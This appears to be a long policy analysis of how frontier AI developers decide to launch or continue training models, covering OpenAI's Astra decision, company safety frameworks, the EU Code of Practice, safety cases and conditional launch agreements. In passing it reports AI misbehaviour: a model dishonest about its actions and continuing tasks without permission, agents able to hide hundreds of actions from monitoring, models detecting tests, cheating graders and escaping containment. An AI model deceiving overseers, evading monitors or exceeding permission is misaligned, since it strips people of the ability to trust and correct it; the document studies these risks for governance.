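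OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it formally placed Astra at Critical. The rule that calls for a halt therefore took full effect only after the company had drawn up new safeguards and resumed the run. This means that whoever decides when to declare a threshold crossed controls when the strictest rule starts to apply. The episode can still be seen as precaution working well, because OpenAI slowed down on suspicion and didn't wait for proof.

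The threshold also left OpenAI wide discretion over what to release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a few testers and gave the model safeguards that might mistake legitimate work for misuse. In November OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and offered it only to selected customers doing authorised security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped OpenAI's researchers build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Although both models are rated Critical, OpenAI relies mainly on refusals and monitoring for Astra and on careful choice of customers for GPT-6 Cyber.

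### The promised rewrite

On August 18, 2026, while Astra's release was still pending, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It explained that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the Critical rating in November, and it does not appear to have published a replacement framework by December 2026.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May, applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the laws of California and the European Union but does not replace it. At the release, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

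OpenAI has added new rules piecemeal since the summer. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. On November 18, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The reviews fill a gap in the 2025 rules, under which a model at High could do a lot of work inside the company before the release gate applied.

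The wording on who reviews these steps is weaker, though. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If that review is optional at the new gates, adding them doesn't necessarily increase scrutiny. A full rewrite should say whether the group must see every decision.

### Five companies' rules

The other large American developers have similar documents: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Companies revise these often, so the table gives the date of each version compared, which may not be the latest. "None stated" means that the document names no one, although a company's board always has its ordinary powers over management.

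| Company and text | Gates | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Safety veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), with stage reviews announced in November 2026 | Release at High; development too at Critical; now also the step to internal deployment | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025), replaced in February 2026 | Training and release | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None stated | Possibly, through the officer |
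| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | General release; large internal deployments at some levels | Staff who prepare the safety case | The "appropriate" corporate governance body | None stated | In effect, if that body is independent of the launch |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Development at the top risk level; release at the next | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | None stated | No |
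| Amazon (February 2025) | Release | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | None stated | No |

Amazon's framework requires senior leaders to approve the planned safeguards before deployment and then review tests of those safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". If a model crosses a threshold, the evaluation team reports this to the senior vice-president for the team that developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president, who perhaps has the strongest interest in launching, is therefore among the first to know. That may be unavoidable, since somebody has to fix the model, but the framework doesn't give the chief security officer the power to stop the launch alone.

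Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions. This seems to be the closest any of the five came to a safety veto. The officer and the chief executive signed off jointly, then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. The policy didn't say what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed, and Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to make the decision or to challenge those who made it.

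Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is built around regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safeguards. It makes any pause depend partly on where rivals stand. A risk report can cover dangers that a fixed threshold would miss, but outsiders can no longer say as easily before a launch what evidence would require Anthropic to stop it.

Under Google DeepMind's rule, a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels can go to general release only after an "appropriate" governance body has found the safety case adequate. This requirement would be a veto if the body's members had no stake in the launch. But the word "appropriate" leaves Google to choose the body, so the strength of the requirement depends on a decision the public doesn't see.

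Meta's framework requires the company to stop development when a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and to withhold release when the model would provide significant help short of that. A leadership team can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further mitigations. As written, the framework applies at an earlier stage than Amazon's rules do, but it does not require a separate safety body to agree to the leadership team's decisions.

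OpenAI is the only one of the five developers whose text clearly states who can reverse the decision. But a board that meets occasionally and depends on management for information will probably reverse few decisions.

### What the EU Code requires

Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) for the European Commission. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which regulates the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon signed, and Meta refused.

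The Code's safety and security chapter requires developers to make a go/no-go decision. A developer must set criteria for acceptable risk beforehand, with a safety margin, then compare the model's risks with them. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or expects them to become unacceptable soon, it must act before proceeding. It can add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it, and must then assess the risks again.

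The developer must explain its decision in a model report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report has to cover:

- why the remaining risks are acceptable
- what foreseeable conditions would make that justification fail
- how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

OpenAI has copied much of this into its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It says that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further measures reduce that risk enough, and that it records the conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. It will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The list of conditions seems particularly useful, because a company that has written down what would change its mind will find it harder to ignore that evidence.

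The developer normally sends its report by the time the model goes on the European market, though in some cases it may send a short version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Unlike the operator of Vogtle 3, it doesn't have to wait for a reply, so the Code is a much weaker check on launch. The AI Office reads the developer's reasons, and the Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but that may be too late if anyone can download the weights.

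The company also sets its own acceptance criteria. The Code requires measurable tiers of risk but doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster for all developers. Two signatories could therefore follow the same procedure, reach opposite decisions about similar models, and both comply.

California's narrower law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle internal deployment, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, so the law probably has more effect by making violations public than by fining developers for them.

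### How twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish them. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work. Scores range from 0% for a criterion that the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored governance and another scored the remaining areas, then two more reviewed everything.

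The median company scored 18% overall, and no company scored above Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54%.

Go/no-go protocols were the strongest part of decision-making. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for saying how they decide whether a model may proceed. The scores for the five companies above show how little this says about anyone's ability to resist management:

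| Company | Overall | Governance | Go/no-go protocol | Challenge to management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | At least 50% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% | 10% or less |

OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee but lost marks on the "challenge" criterion because its leadership can bypass that committee. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit of their AI risks. All twelve scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This is the most worrying of these results for anyone who plans to rely on an outside evaluator's confirmation.

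These numbers measure what the frameworks say, so a careful company would score badly if its framework were terse, and a company could score well despite breaking its promises. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also measured whether a rule exists, not whether it is good, so a threshold that is far too high can still earn marks. SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third. Readers can check for bias in the published reasons for all 780 scores, and the broad result doesn't depend on G42. The company rankings are less reliable, since another index places Google DeepMind well above Meta.

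*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identifies a similar weakness in the 2025 version. The post praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objects that the rules for safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For instance, the 2025 text sets no minimum refusal rate that Astra would have had to meet before launch.

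### A name on the yes

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues address the same weakness by defining control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while this can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Even an expert committee doesn't meet this definition if it can only recommend a delay.

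One proposal is that every developer state publicly who inside the company can stop a project and who is accountable for approving it. An adequate answer needs a named person, a date, and something others can measure. It also needs to show that someone has used the power to stop a project, or tested it under independent observation, or else admit that nobody has.

OpenAI's handling of Astra would pass part of this test. The company gave dates, published some measurements and paused work, though it decided for itself when to stop and restart. It is less clear who was responsible for the decision. Amelia Glaese, the vice-president overseeing safety, explained the new safeguards to reporters, but that doesn't establish that the decision was hers. Under the framework, Altman would be responsible unless he had delegated the decision.

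Naming the chief executive may not change much, since it is already public who runs the company. The proposal is more interesting when applied to earlier decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want records of the smaller choices that make a release hard to stop, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. At OpenAI, someone decided before July 2026 which training runs could go without monitoring. A written record made at the time would show what that person knew and whether anyone objected.

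The record would list the evidence, the challenge, the person who decided, whether the company could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. Somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch would make the challenge before the decision. The public would see a summary that names anyone who overrode a warning. Only an independent supervisor would see the challenger's name, so a junior employee could object without fear of punishment.

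Personal responsibility can make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, and would not punish a reasonable decision that turned out badly. This helps, but a frightened executive may not trust reviewers to tell a reasonable decision from an unreasonable one after a disaster.

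They also want a supervisor with an employee's access, independent funding and the power to stop certain actions, including very large training runs and the release of models above a stated capability level. A company can publish names and records on its own, but giving an outsider the power to stop it requires at least a contract, and eventually a law if that power is to bind a company that wants to withdraw.

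The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from the referee to the flight recorder, and claim that having to sign doesn't slow surgeons, pilots or auditors. They don't measure this, and they concede that the governance theory they draw on doesn't prove their measures will work. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose. Still, naming a decider and writing a record beforehand would be a very small burden on a developer compared with a delayed launch, so the case for these measures doesn't need to be especially strong.

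### When the seller writes the rules

The main objection to safety frameworks is that the company judging whether a model is safe enough also sells the model and can change the test. OpenAI's leaders accept the remaining risk on everyone else's behalf and are also responsible for revenue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The conflict of interest exists whether or not the state proves this.

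Companies have changed their rules at convenient times. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights to cover fewer insider threats, and about a week later it launched the first model to which it applied that standard. Neither change proves bad faith, because a company could make the same edit after learning something about its safeguards or in order to launch on time.

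Karnofsky replies that nobody knows enough yet to write permanent rules. Developers have to guess which capabilities will matter and which safeguards will work, and some guesses will be wrong. If they can't revise a commitment, they'll either make it too vague to break or refuse to make it. Voluntary commitments let companies try out rules that governments can later improve and enforce. Karnofsky has a personal stake, since he is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, but the argument holds up fairly well on its merits. A framework written in December 2023 and never revised would have focused on release and not covered much of what went wrong in July 2026.

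It is a much better defense of changing the rules for future models than of changing them for a model already awaiting a launch decision. OpenAI handled this reasonably well. It announced a rewrite of its framework during the Astra decision, but applied the existing Critical level to Astra instead of waiting for a softer one. The company held back training at some commercial cost, which is evidence that frameworks sometimes restrain the developers that write them.

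Stelling and colleagues complain that missing change logs make it hard to tell honest adaptation from backsliding. OpenAI's process for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this, because the company publishes material changes with its reasons within 30 days. Several officials may propose an update, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel, and the company takes material changes to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". But it is not clear that anyone outside management has to approve a change, and the public may hear about it only after the company has used it.

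A better rule would keep the old launch conditions for any model that has already begun its evaluation. If those conditions proved mistaken, the developer could still proceed, but it would have to record a waiver giving the reason and naming the person who granted it.

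## Safety cases as the evidence for a launch

A safety framework may allow a release once safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced a risk, but the developer still has to explain why its safeguards are sufficient. Good test results aren't enough on their own. The developer also needs an argument that connects the results to the risk, which engineers in several older industries write down as a safety case.

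*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including petrochemicals and transport, adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Until then, companies mostly had to follow detailed design rules, and a company that followed them all had little reason to ask whether its plant was safe.

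### What goes into a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- **Objective:** the top claim, for instance that the yearly chance of a disaster of a given size is below a stated limit.
- **Scope:** the exact model, who may use it and how, which safeguards are running, and how long the case stays valid.
- **Arguments:** smaller claims that together imply the top claim, with the reasons why they do.
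- **Evidence:** test results, expert judgements and records that support the smaller claims.

The scope also lists the assumptions. In a sketched case for a typical chatbot, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvements in tools and prompts, and for further training on the order of 10% of the computing power used in pretraining. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new case. These limits give a developer a way to decide which changes to a model need a new review. NASA can decide this more easily because it knows what has changed on a spacecraft.

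Small differences in how the top claim defines a catastrophe can change whether the claim holds. In an early paper on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues counted thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. If a model helped someone kill 5,000 people, a claim of "no catastrophe" would be false under the lower threshold but might still be true under the higher one.

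A good case also lists known defeaters, the safety engineering term for reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. For example, a model may have refused every dangerous request in a test because it detected that it was being tested.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests on Astra show why the argument in a safety case matters as much as the test results. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, but it wouldn't necessarily stop 91.5% of attackers, since an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, about 59% of attackers would succeed within ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban someone who keeps trying, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. A safety case requires the developer to address repeated attempts, which a list of passed tests would leave out.

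The developer also carries the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it isn't, so missing evidence counts against the launch. The night before Challenger flew, Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite rule and had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

### Four kinds of argument

Much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI builds on the 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues summarise the four kinds of argument it proposed:

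| Argument | What the developer tries to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried |
| Control | Measures around the model would prevent the harm |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause harm but reliably doesn't |
| Deference | Other AI systems have verified that the model won't cause harm |

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected the earliest safety cases to rely on inability, the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because developers already tested for dangerous capabilities. They also expected this argument to stop working as models improved. For cybersecurity, it stopped working by September 2026 at the latest, when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. The remaining arguments are harder to support. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for any of them, and noted that developers would come to depend on them just as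 mistakes became more serious.

Researchers have since filled in some of this. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its staff have published templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Other researchers have worked on tests for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developer, and on how to state confidence in a whole argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added forms of safety case to their frameworks. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that the few developers using safety cases cover only some of a model's risks.

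### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The developer can't argue that the model lacks this ability, so it argues that its safeguards keep the risk low enough. The numbers in this example are invented.

The top claim is that the release adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope is one version of the model, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers and can't retrain. The case expires after six months. Five smaller claims support the top one:

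| Claim | Evidence | Partner who supplies it | If the evidence is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 people a year will seriously try to get help with such a weapon | Threat assessments and records of past attempts | Government analysts | Use a higher number agreed beforehand |
| Refusals and filters stop 90% of them | Skilled testers' attempts to get past the safeguards | Outside evaluators | Assume that the safeguards stop nobody |
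| Monitoring catches 80% of the rest in time | Planted test accounts and response times | Safeguards staff, checked by another team | Assume that monitoring catches nobody |
| The help leads to an attack of this size, which wouldn't otherwise have happened, in 1 in 1,000 of the remaining cases | Studies of how much the model helps novices, and expert judgement | Outside biosecurity specialists | Hold the release |
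| The version on sale is the one that was tested, and nobody can copy its weights | Access records and attempted break-ins | Security staff and the cloud host | Hold the release |

The first four claims combine into an estimate of attacks per year:

20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0004

That is 1 in 2,500, below the limit. The last claim isn't in the sum because the whole calculation depends on it, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards.

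**Late evidence.** If the safeguards staff haven't finished testing the monitoring, the decider assumes it catches nobody. The risk rises to 1 in 500, twice the limit, and the decision is no-go until the results arrive. If the outside evaluators are late, the same rule gives a risk of 1 in 250. But the developer could offer the model only to vetted customers in the meantime. If vetting cut the number of people seriously seeking a weapon from 20 to 2, the risk would fall to 1 in 2,500, even with no credit for the refusals and filters. This would be a conditional go, and it would need new evidence that the vetting works, probably from the staff who check customers' identities.

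**A failed piece of evidence.** Suppose the evaluators deliver on time but report a jailbreak that gets 90% of attackers past the filters. The risk is now about 1 in 280, which is over the limit, so the decider can't approve a general release. The developer can repair the filters and ask the evaluators to look for other jailbreaks, since repeating the old one would show only that the developer had blocked it. It can also narrow the release, as in the previous case. The decider shouldn't raise the limit to 1 in 250 after seeing the result. Doing so would be a waiver, and the developer should record it as one.

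Multiplying the numbers in the example is valid only if people who get past the refusals are no better than anyone else at avoiding the monitoring, and they're probably much better. If monitoring caught only 40% of them, the risk would be 1 in 833 and the release would fail. An attacker who posts a jailbreak online may also help all the others. The safety case should include both doubts, and the developer should ask the evaluators to test refusals and monitoring together.

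The expert judgement is weaker still. Nobody can measure how often a would-be attacker with good advice succeeds in killing 1,000 people, and if the specialists' estimate is ten times too low, the risk is 1 in 250. The EU's code of practice asks for a safety margin to cover errors of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues list what the margin should allow for, including tests that underestimate the model, improvements after the tests, and people getting around the safeguards. They also find that developers often leave the margin out. The margin here is a factor of two and a half, which is clearly too thin for an estimate that might be off by a factor of ten.

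The calculation still shows the decider where more work would help. Another week of testing the monitoring could change the decision, but there is no use in measuring the refusal rate more precisely as long as the experts disagree by a factor of ten. The calculation also shows how hard it would be to meet a strict limit. In their chatbot sketch, Buhl and colleagues use a limit of one in ten million a year for an event with 1,000 deaths. To meet that limit, the developer here would need to show that its risk was 4,000 times lower than it estimates, and no test of refusals or monitoring could come close to showing that.

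The case also covers only one danger. A complete decision would consider cyberattacks, theft of the weights and the model's own behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers rarely say how they combine such risks. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block a model that is otherwise safe. Some industries let a company offset a risk with a larger reduction elsewhere. This would be hard to defend for a biological weapon, since people killed in an attack gain nothing from better protection against fraud. A separate limit for each catastrophic risk, with no offsetting between them, seems a reasonable default.

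### From the case to a decision

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker receives it and makes the decision. They suggest that within a company, separate teams should write and review the case, and senior management should decide.

The developer should start writing the safety case while planning the training run. An early sketch shows which evidence the developer will need and which safeguards it has to build into the model, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. It also gives partners more notice. If a September release depends on an evaluator's report, telling the evaluator in March rather than August gives them time to hire people, agree on access and finish the report on time.

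The reviewer mainly checks whether the smaller claims, if true, imply the top claim, and whether the evidence supports those smaller claims. In the example, a reviewer could accept every test result and still reject the case, because the multiplication isn't valid if skilled attackers beat both safeguards. The reviewer should also repeat some of the tests, since a developer can make honest mistakes in setting them up.

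Choosing the reviewer is difficult. An internal safety team knows the model but works for the company that wants to sell it. An ethics board is more independent but has less time and less practical experience with frontier models. Buhl and colleagues suggest that outsiders could supply evidence, answer the reviewer's questions on particular points, or review the whole case. They don't think a developer should wait for outsiders to be available before writing safety cases.

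They want developers to promise not to release future models until a safety case has passed internal review, but they also warn deciders not to rely on safety cases while the methods are immature and reviewers lack experience. The two pieces of advice are consistent if a good safety case is necessary for a launch but not enough to justify one. A decider could then reject a model because its case is poor, or because an experienced engineer remains worried despite a decent case.

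After release, the developer should keep the safety case up to date. If the case depends on a 90% success rate for refusals and filters, staff should measure that rate among real users. A new jailbreak or a significant improvement to the model should trigger another review. A safety case is more useful for this than a report written for launch day, because everyone can see which claim has failed and what depended on it.

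Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways in some countries must approve a safety case before they grant a licence. For AI, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government could at first only receive safety cases, then take on the power to block a release if evidence of serious risk emerges. They prefer safety cases to fixed rules for frontier models because nobody knows enough to write good rules yet. However, approval depends on the regulator's judgement, so a persuasive but inadequate case may sometimes pass.

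### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most work on safety cases is about release. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would apply them earlier, before a frontier RL run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

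A detailed Chinese account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describe three areas that the documentation should cover:

- **Alignment training.** The developer should show that training doesn't reward misbehaviour. AI agents and human staff would look for tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and staff would track how often the model notices that it is being tested. The automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because a model that learns to please them might hide its intentions from the monitors that read it.
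- **Containment.** The model shouldn't be able to leave its test environment. The developer would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the environment and every service within reach, and would store records of the agents' actions so that nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** The system should catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

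These claims make the case a mix of trustworthiness and control arguments. In November, OpenAI said it relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain about a model's alignment. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Someone from another team would look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report that the training team must answer. The case would then go to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, each of whom would have a veto. The head of safety's veto would be a change from OpenAI's 2025 framework, which gave its safety staff no such power. The board's safety committee would have access to the case, and auditors could check its claims.

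卜 also reports that the leaders responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, with consequences in their performance reviews. This is close to the named responsibility that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, at least inside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a further precaution, against faults that pass from one generation of models to the next. Staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as grading answers or producing training data, so that they can undo the effects.

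A newly discovered problem can also invalidate a case after approval, so the developer should have a plan to pause every run that depends on the failed claim. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an example of such a problem in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems. Agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a safety case, a reported fix would remain an open item until somebody had checked it.

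The published accounts leave several important things unspecified:

- how much risk is acceptable, so the case has no measurable top claim
- how much misbehaviour the monitoring may miss, and how quickly staff must answer an alert
- which runs count as "frontier"
- whether the chief executive or the board can overrule a veto
- whether any outsider must accept the case before training continues.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines also cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases, but it doesn't appear to have published any, so outsiders can't tell how closely they follow the September guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. That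 judgement looks fair, since the veto and the dissent report would be valuable even if the written cases remained fairly crude.

### When the answer comes first

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented its part of the safety case as complete in 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the last phase, which ran into 2005.

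*The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry report, found that the people who prepared the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the customer accepted the case without understanding how much was missing. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the approval without checking the work properly.

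An AI developer could easily do the same. By the time it writes a safety case for release, it may have spent heavily on training and promised the model to customers. The staff who write the case know which answer the company hopes for, and they can be slightly too generous at many points in a structured argument. In the worked example, they could get a go decision without lying, just by picking the optimistic end of the specialists' range.

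Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases partly because he thinks they harm people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that a badly made one becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everybody already wanted to believe. That describes the Nimrod case well. Their reply doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because the people inside an organisation may not notice which kind of safety case they are writing.

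Buhl and colleagues conclude that a capable reviewer is essential, citing the Nimrod inquiry among their evidence. The Nimrod had a formally independent reviewer, but this achieved little because the reviewer didn't look hard enough. OpenAI's dissent report is more promising in this respect, because its writer's job is to find faults, and a writer who returns an empty report has visibly failed to do it.

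A related idea, proposed by Clymer and colleagues, is for an outsider to write a full "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, which the decider reads alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This shows that the idea lacks support in established practice, but not that it would work badly for AI. A defence ministry can usually demand whatever information it likes from a supplier and have its own engineers question it. An AI company's board is in a much weaker position, so it might benefit more from hearing the opposing argument.

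Outsiders can look for signs that the decision was still open when the developer wrote the safety case. They can check whether the developer set the limit before it saw the results, whether it had already announced a release date, and whether a review has ever stopped a model. On the last point, OpenAI can cite GPT-6.1 Astra, which it didn't release. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, the company's head of safety systems said the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and would continue tasks without asking permission. The decision not to release it is evidence that bad results can change the company's plans, whether or not anyone had written them up as a safety case.

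### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue more broadly that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but leave out much of what engineers in those industries do. If the methods differ too much, the track record of those industries no longer supports AI safety cases.

Their main example is timing. Engineers in other industries build a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. A test flight that doesn't crash adds some confidence but can't replace those decisions. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what to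 remove from the training data and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

The complaint is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting early and updating the case after release but say much less about how. OpenAI's proposal partly answers the complaint by moving the case into training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case by stage, because choices at one stage affect the others. A developer with six gates needs a decision at each, so it can hardly avoid some splitting. It could keep a single case and extend it at every gate, so that the people approving a release can still see the concerns of those who approved the training run.

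They also find gaps in the reasoning itself. In one published template, the researchers use test results as direct support for a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but don't argue why those results are enough. Such an argument is the main difference between a safety case and a list of passed tests, and its absence is easy to overlook.

Another gap concerns the risk that remains after a developer has done what it can. In established practice, a named risk owner either accepts that risk or pays for more work. British regulators expect companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means continuing until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this standard helps with a mathematical problem in AI. If a developer treats human extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny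 chance of it outweighs everything else, and no model could pass. The British standard gives the decider a point at which to stop reducing risk. But a company under commercial pressure could use it as an excuse to reject many improvements as disproportionate.

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own example of a safety case, about weapons and about models that pretend to be aligned, and support it with measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. The sketch covers more of the model's life than most AI safety cases. But its top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", has no stated probability, which would make it hard to use in a launch decision. A case for an actual launch would need a limit that it could fail to meet.

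Ziosi and colleagues leave open the question of when safety cases are appropriate for frontier AI at all, and better technique may not resolve their doubt. Engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, where they could list most of the ways a system might fail. The method loses much of its value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, for example, few reviewers would probably have asked whether hundreds of test agents might find each other and work together. A long document full of evidence may also make people feel safer than they are.

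Buhl and colleagues reasonably reply that if nobody can write an adequate case for a very capable model, the developer shouldn't deploy it. The difficulty then lies in the technology, and a different kind of document wouldn't remove it. Their reply depends heavily on the decision-maker treating a weak case as a no-go, even when the model is finished and a rival is already selling something similar. They also admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

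## Agreements that make a launch depend on an outside partner

A developer can usually launch a model without waiting for evidence from outsiders, even if its safety case relies on that evidence. Under a conditional launch agreement, the developer promises to wait for a partner's confirmation. Microsoft and OpenAI had the best-known such agreement in AI. Their joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before release, but GPT-4 reached users in India without the board's approval. A former OpenAI executive has also testified that Sam Altman misled her about whether another model could skip review.

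### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019, running its models in Microsoft data centres and building products on them. Microsoft (2023) says, in an account of its safety policies for the British government, that the board's review process dates to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use downstream, such as in a product. Staff wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

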